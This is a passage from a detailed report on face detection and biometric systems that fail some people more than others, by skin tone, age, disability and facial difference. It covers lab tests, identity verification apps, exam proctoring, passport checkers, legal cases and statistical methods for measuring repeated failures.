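| Skin, lightest to darkest | 0.45% to 8.03% | 0.28% to 24.34% | 0.32% to 5.91% |
| Head covering, without and with | 1.43% and 8.89% | 1.79% and 7.27% | 1.03% and 7.94% |
| Glasses, without and with | 1.43% and 9.04% | 1.79% and 11.88% | dropped |
| Age, youngest to oldest | 0.53% to 4.40% | dropped | dropped |
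| Height, shortest to tallest | dropped | dropped | 0.02% to 22.80% |

The 24.34% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Height had the largest effect on Dlib, which missed tall people far more often. Two detectors run on the same photographs can therefore miss different people, and a buyer who replaces one old detector with another may only change who is missed.

The evidence that the OpenCV detector caused System B's failures is strong but indirect. The researchers did not run System B's exact software, which added an eye detector to the frontal one, and they tested on photographs from a different camera. Age predicted failure on the live kiosk but not in either detector test, so something else about System B may have caused the age effect. The photographs also showed only people System A's detector had found. That excluded just two people here, but photographs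 from a system that missed more people would have left out many more.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), every detector tested also did significantly worse on people whom annotators had placed in the darker half of a six-point skin scale, which shows that the pattern is not limited to one library. The study used stored images with artificial noise, and annotators judged skin type by eye, so its results do not show how often a particular kiosk would miss someone.

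### The technology rallies and the airport systems

DHS had seen similar patterns in its yearly "rallies", in which volunteers walk through commercial systems at the same Maryland facility. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that failures to acquire were more common among volunteers with darker skin. In its results, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. The median system fell short of the rally's threshold for people with darker skin, and the worst had a gap of 10% by skin tone.

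Most of the detailed rally analysis concerns match scores, which exist only for people the camera captured. Skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and matching algorithm. In the 148 combinations from 2019 and 2020 that Sirotin and Vemury modelled, the best model included measured skin lightness 61% of the time and race 6%, and never included race without lightness. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* reports similar results from a later round, with lower scores for darker skin in 57% of models and an effect of eyewear in 96%. Score differences probably understate the gap between groups, because a camera's worst pictures never reach the matcher.

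The rallies also suggest that some failures start with the camera. Vemury and Sirotin measured more than 1,000 volunteers and found facial L* values from 23 to 66. Commercial systems often returned pictures that were too dark or too bright, or had the wrong colours. The colour charts that engineers use to calibrate cameras cover that range of skin lightness unevenly. A detector that compares light and dark patches has less contrast to use when the camera underexposes the face, so the camera and the detector may both contribute to a failure.

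In January 2025 DHS published a review of eight of its uses of face technology. For the airport systems, it drew on tests with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says*. The units at ordinary security checkpoints captured faces and matched them to identity cards more than 99% of the time, without significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone. In a pilot for PreCheck, a programme for pre-screened travellers, matching was also more than 99% accurate, but the system captured faces only 93% of the time.

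The cause was again a face detector. Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems* quotes the review's finding that the detector was accurate 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone and self-reported race, gender and age. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, responded by adding a manual photograph step, which takes two or three seconds per traveller. The pilot's 7% failure rate is almost the same as System B's, but Cook and colleagues do not identify their kiosks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

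The tests in the same review could miss small gaps. In one round, on border systems, differences in matching success between groups ranged from under 1% to 3%. DHS had designed that round to detect only differences of 5% or more, so it could not tell whether these smaller ones were real. System B's gap between Black and White volunteers was 5.4 percentage points, which a test of that sensitivity could barely have detected.

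### Proving identity with a phone

Many people now encounter face recognition on their own phones, when a bank or government agency asks for a selfie and a photo of an identity document. The software has to extract features from both pictures, and many services also run a liveness check. Starting in 2023, DHS tested these steps separately.

For the matching step, 1,633 volunteers provided identity documents and selfies taken on three models of phone, in both controlled and uncontrolled conditions. DHS ran software from sixteen vendors offline on the stored images. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that 14 of the 16 systems extracted features from more than 99% of selfies. Only 6 did as well on documents, and three could not process even half of them. Rotated photographs were a common problem. Biometric Update's *Understanding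 the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* attributes 55% of all the errors found to document extraction.

If the software cannot process someone's driving licence, it has nothing to compare their face with, even though the face itself may be easy to capture. A traveller with no usable photograph in the airport gallery has much the same problem. Results also varied somewhat by the state that issued the document, a pattern testers would miss if they broke results down only by age, sex and skin tone.

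The group differences for selfies were mostly small. Of the 48 combinations of 16 systems and three phones, 44 kept extraction failures below 1% for every demographic group with controlled selfies, and 41 did so with uncontrolled ones. In the remaining combinations, uncontrolled selfies produced more errors for men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin. But the test used pictures that volunteers had already managed to take, so it could not detect people who give up because the app never accepts their selfie.

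A 2025 follow-up used a similar design, with 1,632 volunteers and 16 vendors. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that five vendors met all the goals, which covered extraction failures as well as matching errors. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some systems still failed when cropping the face from the document, and that for a couple of vendors these failures differed between demographic groups.

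Liveness checks turned away far more genuine users. DHS tested 21 such checks with 660 people. Six were "active", meaning the user has to do something on request, such as move their head, and 15 were "passive". Biometric Update reports that the active systems accepted genuine users between 41% and 94% of the time, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. The median passive system made no errors, although the worst accepted only 62% of genuine users.

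Older people may find it harder than younger people to see an instruction or carry it out in time, which could explain the age gap. The published rates cannot confirm or rule this out because they combine all the reasons a person might not get through. The passive results suggest that operators can avoid most of these rejections. Two passive and two active systems stopped every attack, so strong security did not require an active check.

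Small tests of liveness checks can find no errors in any group even when the true error rates differ between groups. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that its system accepted every genuine selfie from 148 volunteers. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without errors, the true rejection rate could still be 2%. For a subgroup of 30 volunteers, it could be 10%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst age groups on System B.

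### The whole process, at home

The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested the entire remote identity verification process on people's own phones and in their own surroundings. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for 3,991 people, who each tried five vendors' products in random order between August 2023 and April 2024. The paper refers to the vendors by animal names.

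To decide whether a vendor treated groups differently, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the participants and recorded how far each group's rejection rate moved by chance. They used the largest of these movements to set a margin around the vendor's average rejection rate, and labelled the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it.

| Vendor | Genuine users rejected | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
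|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black; darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | none |

Hedgehog rejected more than half of all genuine users, yet no group's rate fell outside its margin. Groups inside the margin may still have had different rates that the study could not distinguish from chance. With a margin of 8 points, a group could do noticeably worse without being flagged. Only 576 participants placed themselves in the darkest four of the ten skin tones, which widened the margins. Fatima and colleagues note that this group's rejection rate was also close to the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. Including Dingo, the darkest-skinned group was near or above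 the upper limit for four of the five vendors. That is hard to attribute to luck alone, although the five results are not independent because the same people tried every product.

The study measured whether users passed, which is what they care about, but not which step rejected them. A rejection could come from the camera, the quality check, the document, the matcher or the liveness check, and an expired licence counted the same as a face the software could not find. The comparison with the DHS tests suggests that documents and liveness checks caused many of the rejections, but nobody can confirm that from the totals.

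The study also left out people who started but did not finish all five products. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the error rates too low, since people who struggled with the technology were probably more likely to quit. If a hypothetical 400 more people had given up because they could not get a usable picture, counting them as failures would raise the best vendor's rate from 10.5% to almost 19%. Recruitment was similarly limited to people with a suitable phone.

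### Do quality scores differ between groups?

Researchers now study whether quality checks are harder for some groups to pass, partly because governments are writing quality standards into their systems. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began registering travellers at its external borders in October 2025, stores a facial image for each traveller and requires it to meet an international standard.

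Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, tested the measures in the newer ISO/IEC standard for face quality by running OFIQ, a free program that implements the standard, on four collections of photographs. They labelled the skin tone of 902 people by hand on the ten-step Monk scale. The overall quality score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones, and neither age nor gender made a clear difference to any measure. However, the component scores for average brightness and dynamic range (roughly the spread between the darkest and lightest parts of the picture) fell as skin got darker.

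An operator that rejects pictures on the overall score alone would, on this evidence, treat skin tones much alike, but one that also sets a minimum brightness would reject more people with dark skin, even if their photographs were good. Kabbani and colleagues call such variation unacceptable because the score is supposed to rate the picture, not the person.

Before scoring anything, however, they discarded every image in which the software found no face. The study therefore did not test the step at which the OpenCV detector missed up to a quarter of the darkest-skinned people, and its reassuring result applies only to faces a detector has already found. The photographs also came from existing collections, and only adults between 20 and 80 were numerous enough to compare by age.

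In another study, DHS researchers ran OFIQ alongside 16 commercial face recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value 'extremely limited' for its biometrics use cases*, the systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ had rated very low, and filtering out the low scores did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, taking a second picture did not improve the quality much either. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency also found that poor scores do not always predict matching failures.

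*Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, 2026) is more favourable, reporting that OFIQ did best in a NIST comparison of how well quality scores identify the pictures worth discarding. Both accounts can be true, because a score can be the best available predictor of matching errors and still have little practical value when modern matchers make very few errors.

Busch lists differences between groups in operational data as an open research task and presents a new dataset that could help. Its makers measured each person's skin color with a colorimeter and photographed them with two cameras at five exposures, from a quarter of the normal level to four times as much. Because each face appears at every exposure, researchers can separate the effect of skin color from that of bad lighting, which they cannot do with collections of found photographs.

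### Fingers, irises and disability

There is less evidence on fingerprints and irises, and it is older. Stiffness that comes with age can make fingerprints harder to capture, and so can manual work, which wears down the ridges. To use an iris camera, a person must hold their eyes open and steady at the right height and distance, which is difficult for some people with impaired sight or movement.

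In 2005, when the government was planning to add biometrics to passports and identity cards, the UK Passport Service reported a trial of face, iris and fingerprint enrolment. It tested volunteers and a separately recruited group of disabled people. Disabled participants had more trouble enrolling than the others, especially with iris scans. Sensors have changed a great deal since then, so the trial is not evidence of how often today's equipment fails. It also mainly tested enrolment, and a person who enrols with the help of a patient member of staff may still struggle at an unattended gate.

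Recruiting disabled people as a separate group is still worth copying. Cook and colleagues recorded seven traits, and Fatima and colleagues compared groups by age, gender, race and skin tone, but neither analysis includes disability. Volunteers in the kiosk test stood on a floor marker, so the test did not measure how either kiosk would handle someone in a wheelchair.

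## What happens when deployed systems fail to perceive people?

The operator of a live system rarely knows who stood in front of the camera, so evidence about real failures comes from researchers who obtain a system's output, journalists who test it from outside, and people who complain or go to court. This evidence varies a lot in strength. Researchers have measured how often one exam-monitoring product lost sight of students, but the only evidence about a US border app is testimony from people who tried to use it and the groups that helped them.

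### Students whom exam software cannot find

During the pandemic, many universities held exams online and used software that watches students through a webcam and flags possible cheating. A missing face counts as a warning sign. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, studied one such product, Respondus Monitor, at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They used the reports instructors received on 357 students in four large courses and grouped the students by skin tone.

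| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

In a one-hour exam, these averages mean the software would detect no face for about 13 minutes for a student in the darker group and about 5 minutes for one in the lighter group. Some students did look away or lean out of view, so the researchers watched the videos of the 298 students whose recordings were still available. They found no significant difference between groups in how often students covered their faces or left the frame. They saw possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black, and the software had ranked 8 of the 12 as low priority for review.

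The study measured the failure, but its size is uncertain. The darker group was small, and the researchers judged skin tone from a photograph that the software took at the start of the exam, presumably in the same room and light. A student in a dim room would look darker in that photograph and also be harder to detect, which would exaggerate the link between skin tone and detection. Self-reported race does not depend on lighting, and the software detected Black students' faces for less of the exam than White students' faces. The lighting in the videos did not differ significantly by race.

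Some instructors turn on alerts that interrupt students whenever the software stops detecting their face. The later consequences of the flags for students are less clear. The university has records of three cheating cases in which the software's output was supporting evidence and none in which it was the main evidence. But instructors said informally that many of them use the flags as their main way of spotting cheating and rarely report the cases to the university.

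Other students could not get into the exam at all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who tried to log in to a practice bar exam and got the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." He tried more light, then moved to the bathroom, the brightest room in his flat. Khan suspected that his dark skin was the cause, but one person's login attempts cannot establish that.

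### The Pocornie case

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took a similar complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute rules on discrimination, but its rulings are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages. During exams in 2020–21, Pocornie repeatedly got the messages "face not found" or "room too dark" from Proctorio, the university's monitoring software. She sometimes lost access to the questions and had to log in again, and she sat with a lamp shining in her face.

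The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed discrimination in the first of its two rulings, and its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), explains why. Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, and under EU case law a person in that position can rely on more general evidence. She had research showing that face detection works less well on dark skin, and the university agreed that she had sometimes had trouble. That was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, which had little evidence in its defence at that point. Proctorio's supplier had commissioned an outside study, but it was not public, and according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the university had given no average login times for other students.

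The university then had ten weeks to produce more evidence, and in October 2023 the Institute found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that the Institute found she had no more problems than other students, and that hers came from causes such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. The Institute added that such software might still discriminate in other situations. It did rule against the university for its handling of her complaint, which had waited seven months. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, and the university apologised.

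Both sides agreed that Pocornie had been inconvenienced, but the Institute did not accept the cause she alleged. The comparison with other students is the university's best evidence. The point about glasses is weaker, because glasses and dark skin can add to each other's effect, as they did in the kiosk test by Cook and colleagues. Separating the two effects requires data on many students, including their skin tone, which a complainant cannot collect. Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Dutch Racism and Technology Center that supported Pocornie, said the outcome showed how hard it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates.

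### Passport photographs

The UK government's passport website checks photographs automatically and warns applicants if a picture seems to break the rules, for instance because the mouth is open. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) describes a test in which journalists ran 1,130 photographs of politicians from around the world, balanced by gender and skin tone, through the website. Every photograph met the official standard, so every "poor quality" verdict was a mistake.

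The checker wrongly faulted 22% of photographs of dark-skinned women and 14% of those of light-skinned women, compared with 15% for dark-skinned men and 9% for light-skinned men. Women with the darkest skin were four times as likely to get a poor rating as women with the lightest. Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reviewed the code and reproduced the results, so this is the best-checked of the public cases. The test covers the version of the checker in use in 2020. It used official portraits, which may be better lit than the pictures people take at home, so the error rates for applicants could have been higher.

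Applicants could override the checker's verdict. Joshua Bada, whose lips the checker mistook for an open mouth, wrote "My mouth is closed, I just have big lips", according to Bailiwick Express' *Home Office admits it knew passport photo checker had issues*. Elaine Owusu also overrode the check after it rejected five of her photographs, and avoided paying for a professional picture. Cat Hallam, who tried ten photographs over a week, told the technology news site DIGIT that people may hesitate to override the check because the website warns of problems if a photograph falls short of the standard.

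The Home Office, the ministry responsible, knew about the problem before launch. Its user research had found that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photograph. It said in reply to a freedom of information request that "overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy", as quoted in the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*. But an overall figure can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 3% of applicants had very dark skin and the check wrongly faulted 30% of them and 10% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 10.6%, barely above the 10% it would be without the problem.

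### An appointment to ask for asylum

From January 2023, people seeking asylum at the US-Mexico border booked appointments through CBP One, an app from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They had to take a live photograph of themselves each time they opened it. Aid groups soon reported that the app rejected the photographs of many Black and darker-skinned people. In the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications*, Guerline Jozef of the Haitian Bridge Alliance said she had tried and failed for up to an hour and a half to get the app to accept pictures of two families. Erika Pinheiro of the legal aid group Al Otro Lado said that some migrants stood under construction-site lights to take their picture. The Border Chronicle's *Facing Bias* had similar accounts from shelters in Reynosa and Tijuana, at opposite ends of the border.

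Consistent reports from separate places are decent evidence that the app failed some people, but not that it failed darker-skinned people more often. Groups that mainly help Black migrants will mostly see failures that affect Black migrants, and the published accounts include no count of failures among lighter-skinned users for comparison. Pinheiro thought that old phones and weak signals also played a part. Given the controlled tests, the claim that skin colour was the cause is plausible, but it remains an allegation.

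CBP told the BBC that the app "does not utilise facial recognition technology", but its statement did not address whether darker-skinned people had trouble with it. According to the Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns' *CBP One App*, the agency argued that the camera step only checked that a live person was present and did not compare faces with a database. Even if that is true, it does not answer the aid groups' complaint that the app would not take some people's pictures. That can happen in any system that has to find a face, even if it never compares that face with others.

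The BBC described the app as the only way to apply for asylum. Senator Edward Markey wrote a letter disputing that anyone legally needed an appointment (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Calls on DHS to Ditch Mobile App Riddled with Glitches*, 2023). In practice, people who could not get a photograph accepted had to keep trying, often from border towns where migrants faced kidnapping and extortion. The government stopped offering appointments through the app in January 2025.

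### Faces that do not fit the check

Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) reports a survey of 60 people with scars, facial paralysis, birthmarks or conditions that affect the shape of the face. Among those who had tried passport e-gates, 12% said the gates had never worked for them, and another 46% said they worked only occasionally or sometimes. For banking and similar secure apps, 14% said facial recognition never worked.

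The survey drew its respondents from charities' social media followers and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often e-gates fail other people. It is more useful for showing the consequences of failure. One respondent received a job offer but could not complete the criminal record check, because the identity apps did not accept their face as real. Another failed to register with an online medical service, found no human to help and gave up. A third was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office switched off the face check.

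Company figures provide little information about people with facial differences. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, notes that one certified liveness product had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in the laboratory, with no separate result for this group. Face Equality International puts their number at 72 million worldwide, less than 1% of humanity, so a test that recruited 500 people at random would include about four of them.

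Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, went to a bank branch in India in July 2023 to open an account. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that staff insisted she blink for the camera, as the digital identity check required, but she could not because of her injuries. Other survivors could not buy SIM cards for the same reason. Prasun and others petitioned India's Supreme Court, as did Amar Jain, a lawyer with impaired sight.

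On 30 April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (2025), India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to make digital identity checks accessible. ThePrint's *An acid attack survivor could not blink for bank KYC* reports that the court treated digital access as part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. The court's directions included liveness checks that do not depend on blinking. In an August 2025 circular, *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told all banks and payment firms to comply. A copy on the bank's site is now marked "Withdrawn", but withdrawing a circular does not cancel a court order, and Che reports that in January 2026 the National Housing Bank was still instructing lenders to comply. Neither the ruling nor the circulars show whether a customer who cannot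 blink can now open an account from home.

The Indian petitioners won without citing an error rate, because a person who cannot blink will always fail a blink test. Pocornie had to show that a detector worked less well on people like her and that this, rather than her glasses or connection, explained the problems she had on particular days. Courts can assess the first kind of exclusion from a description of the system, but the second requires data that usually only the operator has.

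Some large schemes have exceptions in their rules. Aadhaar, India's national identity number, lets people who lack fingers or irises enrol under a "biometric exception". The EU regulation behind the Entry/Exit System exempts travellers who physically cannot give fingerprints, and in exceptional cases lets officers take the face image from the passport chip when a live picture does not meet the quality standard. An exception at enrolment does not help much if a later check has none. Someone with worn fingertips may enrol without trouble and then fail a fingerprint check at a shop that distributes subsidised food.

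### Why the failures leave so little trace

Some systems record their failures to detect people under the wrong cause. The Louisville software logged its misses as "missing from frame", so an instructor would read a detector's failure as something the student did. Messages such as "room too dark" attribute the failure to lighting, and users who accept that explanation have no reason to complain. When aid groups raised the CBP One problem with the agency, it told them that the problem wasn't real or was probably an internet issue.

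Other failures are never recorded. At Louisville, students with slow connections were more likely to have no video, and students without video were missing from the dataset in which the researchers looked for failures. A survey respondent who had given up on face checks for banking does not appear in any bank's count of rejections.

Workarounds also hide failures. Pocornie finished her exams with a lamp shining in her face, and a migrant had to find a building site at night to get a photograph accepted under a construction light. Both would count as successes even in an end-to-end failure rate.

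In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try an identity app, and it cannot process 60 of them at first. Thirty get through after moving lamps and changing phones, 25 give up, and 5 complain. Complaints suggest a failure rate of 0.5%, and completed applications show no failures. An operator who also counts started applications will see that 30 were never completed, but cannot tell whether the 25 people who left without complaining did so because of the camera or because they lost interest.

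The people affected are badly placed to supply the missing information because they see only their own screens. Several people in the Face Equality International survey could not tell whether the software had failed to read their face or something else had broken. The Entry/Exit System regulation handles one such case better than most by requiring officials to mark the fingerprint field "not applicable" for exempt travellers, which makes it possible to count them.

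### When it is better not to be seen

Being missed is treated as a harm in all of these cases, but in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to help make facial recognition work better on their faces while police and prisons use it against them. On this view, a more accurate system would make unjust policing more effective, and calls for fairer training data distract from the question of whether the system should exist.

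*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes an immigration enforcement campaign in Minnesota in which federal agents used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches government databases for it. Agents scanned people before knowing their immigration status, so they also collected data on citizens. Gurmu and colleagues object that face recognition is less accurate on darker skin, but their larger concern is that Black migrants are exposed to it more often, which better accuracy would not change.

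Being poorly perceived can protect people when a system is used against them, but the protection is uneven. A face that the detector misses never reaches the database, but one that is detected and poorly matched may be linked to someone else, who is then stopped or arrested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the example of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested after a search with a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Exam software is also a form of surveillance, and a student it cannot see is suspected of cheating.

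Hassein's reasoning does not apply to services. An asylum seeker who cannot book an appointment or a customer who cannot open an account gains no privacy when the system misses them, and often has to submit more photographs than other people. The same person can reasonably want CBP One to accept their picture and Mobile Fortify to miss them, because they chose to use CBP One, while an agent pointed Mobile Fortify at them.

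Service and surveillance uses are hard to separate, however. A detector improved for a banking app can also be used in a police camera, and Gurmu and colleagues point out that agencies can reuse biometric data from one encounter in another. Improving a camera therefore solves the service problem but does some harm to people who fear surveillance. Offering a route without face detection avoids this conflict. One example is the in-person identity check that Che describes at Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. Dealing with a person can be distressing too, though. One e-gate user in the Face Equality International survey dreads failures because they lead to a border officer, who will probably comment on their face.

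## Do the failures fall on the same people every time?

In a survey, 12% of people with facial differences who had tried passport e-gates said the gates had never worked for them. Trying again does not help these people. A published failure rate doesn't show how many people are in this position, because the rate can be the same whether a few people fail every time or many people fail occasionally.

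Suppose 10,000 people come to a gate that fails to get a usable picture on 5% of first tries and allows three tries. If failures are random, 500 people fail the first try, 25 of them fail the second, and only one or two fail all three, because 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.0125%. If the camera instead never finds the faces of 500 particular people and always finds everyone else's, the first-try failure rate is still 5%. But all 500 also fail the second and third tries and stay outside, 400 times as many as with random failures.

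The operator can nearly solve the problem by allowing one more try if failures are random, but extra tries only lengthen the queue if the same 500 people fail every time. Those people need either new equipment or a fallback on every visit.

A test that gives each person one try cannot show whether the failures fall on the same people every time. Cook and colleagues gave each volunteer one turn at each kiosk, so it is unknown whether System B would have missed the same 44 people the next day. System B failed with 17.74% of the darkest-skinned volunteers, which could mean that it always misses the same people, who make up about that share of the group, or that each person in the group runs about that risk on every try.

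*Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* compares the people being tested to a crate of biased coins. Each person is a coin with its own chance of landing on "fail", and a tester has to draw many coins and flip each one several times. According to the paper, most security applications need only the average over the whole crate. That may be enough for a manager who wants to know how many people a gate will stop in a day, but it doesn't show how many people fail every time.

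### Measuring each person's own failure rate

Three invented tests show what repeated tries reveal. In each, 200 volunteers make five tries, and 50 of the 1,000 tries fail.

| | Chance | Mixed | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with no failures | 154 | 176 | 190 |
| One failure | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| Two failures | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Three failures | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Four failures | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five failures | 0 | 4 | 10 |
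| Failure rate over all tries | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Volunteers who never succeeded | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Intraclass correlation | about 0 | 0.53 | 1 |

The intraclass correlation measures how much one person's tries resemble each other. In the mixed test, 5% of all tries fail, but when one try fails, another try by the same person also fails 55% of the time. The correlation here is the increase from 5% to 55% divided by the largest possible increase, from 5% to 100%, which is 50/95, or 0.53.

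The share of volunteers who never succeeded is easier to explain to the public, but it depends on the number of tries. Someone who passes half the time will fail all three tries one time in eight, and all ten tries about one time in a thousand. A test with three tries therefore counts some people as unable to be perceived by the system when they were merely unlucky.

Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to collect a person's samples on different days if possible. Five tries in five minutes involve the same glasses, the same light and the same cracked fingertip, so a temporary problem looks permanent. If each volunteer makes several tries on each of several days, testers can spot someone who fails all day on Monday but passes on Thursday, which suggests the cause was clothing or lighting. But some volunteers will not come back, and those who failed on the first day have the least reason to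 return. Testers should report how many of the missing volunteers had failed.

### Modelling failures that cluster

The ordinary binomial model gives everyone the same chance of failure, while a beta-binomial model draws each person's chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Two numbers, the average failure rate and the intraclass correlation, then describe the whole population. With an average failure rate of 5%, the model predicts the following.

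| Correlation between one person's tries | Chance that a second try fails after a first failure | People who fail three tries out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0125% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 1.79% |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 4.30% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds negligible, makes being shut out 13 times as common as random failure would.

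*Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates* (Atkinson and Schuckers, 2004) simulated data from the beta-binomial model to check its confidence intervals, and *Using the beta-binomial distribution for the analysis of biometric identification* (Werner and Hanka, 2015) proposed the model for tests of biometric devices. Unless the correlation is exactly 1, the model gives everyone at least a small chance of success, so the predicted share of people shut out shrinks towards zero as tries accumulate. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 1.79% after three tries to 0.57% after ten. This is a serious weakness here, because a person without fingers will not get past a fingerprint scanner however many times they try. Testers who expect such people should add a separate group to the model whose members always fail.

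### Why people count for more than tries

Mansfield and Wayman give a formula for the uncertainty of a failure rate when each of *n* volunteers makes the same number of tries:

V = Σ(pᵢ − p̂)² / [n(n − 1)]

Here pᵢ is the share of tries that failed for volunteer *i*, and p̂ is the average of those shares. V is the variance of the measured rate, and its square root is the standard error. The formula was written for false non-matches, but it also applies to failures to acquire. For the three invented tests it gives standard errors of 0.68 percentage points (chance), 1.22 (mixed) and 1.54 (persistent). A tester who treated the 1,000 tries as 1,000 different people would get 0.69 for all three. Mansfield and Wayman warn that people have made this mistake. In the persistent test, each volunteer's second to fifth tries added no information, so the sample was effectively 200 people.

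A second formula, from the same authors, shows how much extra tries can help. With *m* tries each, a true average failure rate *p*, and personal failure rates that vary around it with variance σ²:

V = σ²/n + [p(1 − p) − σ²]/(mn)

More tries per person shrink only the second term. In the mixed test, giving the same 200 people unlimited tries would cut the standard error only from 1.22 to about 1.12 points, while doubling the number of people would cut it to 0.86. Mansfield and Wayman therefore advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before adding tries.

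Mansfield and Wayman estimate that testing 200 people six times each takes the same effort as testing 240 people once each. By their formula, the 200-person test measures the failure rate more precisely unless the correlation between one person's tries is above 0.8. Only the 200-person test also shows whether anybody fails every time.

Counting linked results as independent is still a common error. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied software that decides whether two images show the same item, such as a product or a landmark. The usual calibration compares every image with every other, so each item appears in many comparisons. A safety margin that treated these comparisons as independent was supposed to hold 95% of the time, but it failed in up to 55% of calibration runs. The study concerns false accepts and did not test faces, but the statistical problem is the same.

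Counting tries also gives more weight to heavy users, who are often the people the system works for. Suppose a camera at an office door always recognises 95 employees, who each use it 200 times, and never finds the faces of 5 others, who each try four times and then ring the bell instead. The log contains 20 failures in 19,020 tries, a rate of 0.1%, although the camera fails for 5% of the staff. Counting tries can also overstate the share of people affected. At the gate that always missed the same 500 travellers, each of them used up all three tries, so 13.6% of tries failed although only 5% of people did.

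Averaging each person's own rate removes this distortion, and Mansfield and Wayman define their error rates this way. But when volunteers make different numbers of tries, the formula they recommend divides all failures by all tries, which again gives more weight to people who tried more often. An average of personal rates is better suited to a question about people, although it is noisier because someone who tried once counts as much as someone who tried fifty times.

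Someone the sensor never captures has no personal false non-match rate, so they are not among the *n* volunteers in the variance formula. To account for these people, testers also have to apply the formula to failures to acquire, counting every attempt.

### Goats, wolves and phantoms

Speech researchers had long used "sheep" for speakers whom software recognised easily and "goats" for those it did not. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, added "lambs", who are easy to imitate, and "wolves", who are good at imitating others, and tested whether speakers really differ in these ways. They used results from a NIST evaluation of speaker recognition, limited to female speakers, one type of microphone and recordings of one length to remove other causes of variation. Among the 39 women with at least five recordings, average scores differed by much more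 than chance would produce if all speakers were equally easy to recognise.

Doddington and colleagues called speakers whom a system has trouble recognizing "goats", and found that the most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for 75% of the misses. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the 1% miss rate they used, all 535 same-speaker trials would produce only about five misses, and they ranked speakers with the same scores that produced the errors. They expected speakers to fall along a continuum instead of into distinct classes, and suggested that the type of phone someone used might explain part of the difference.

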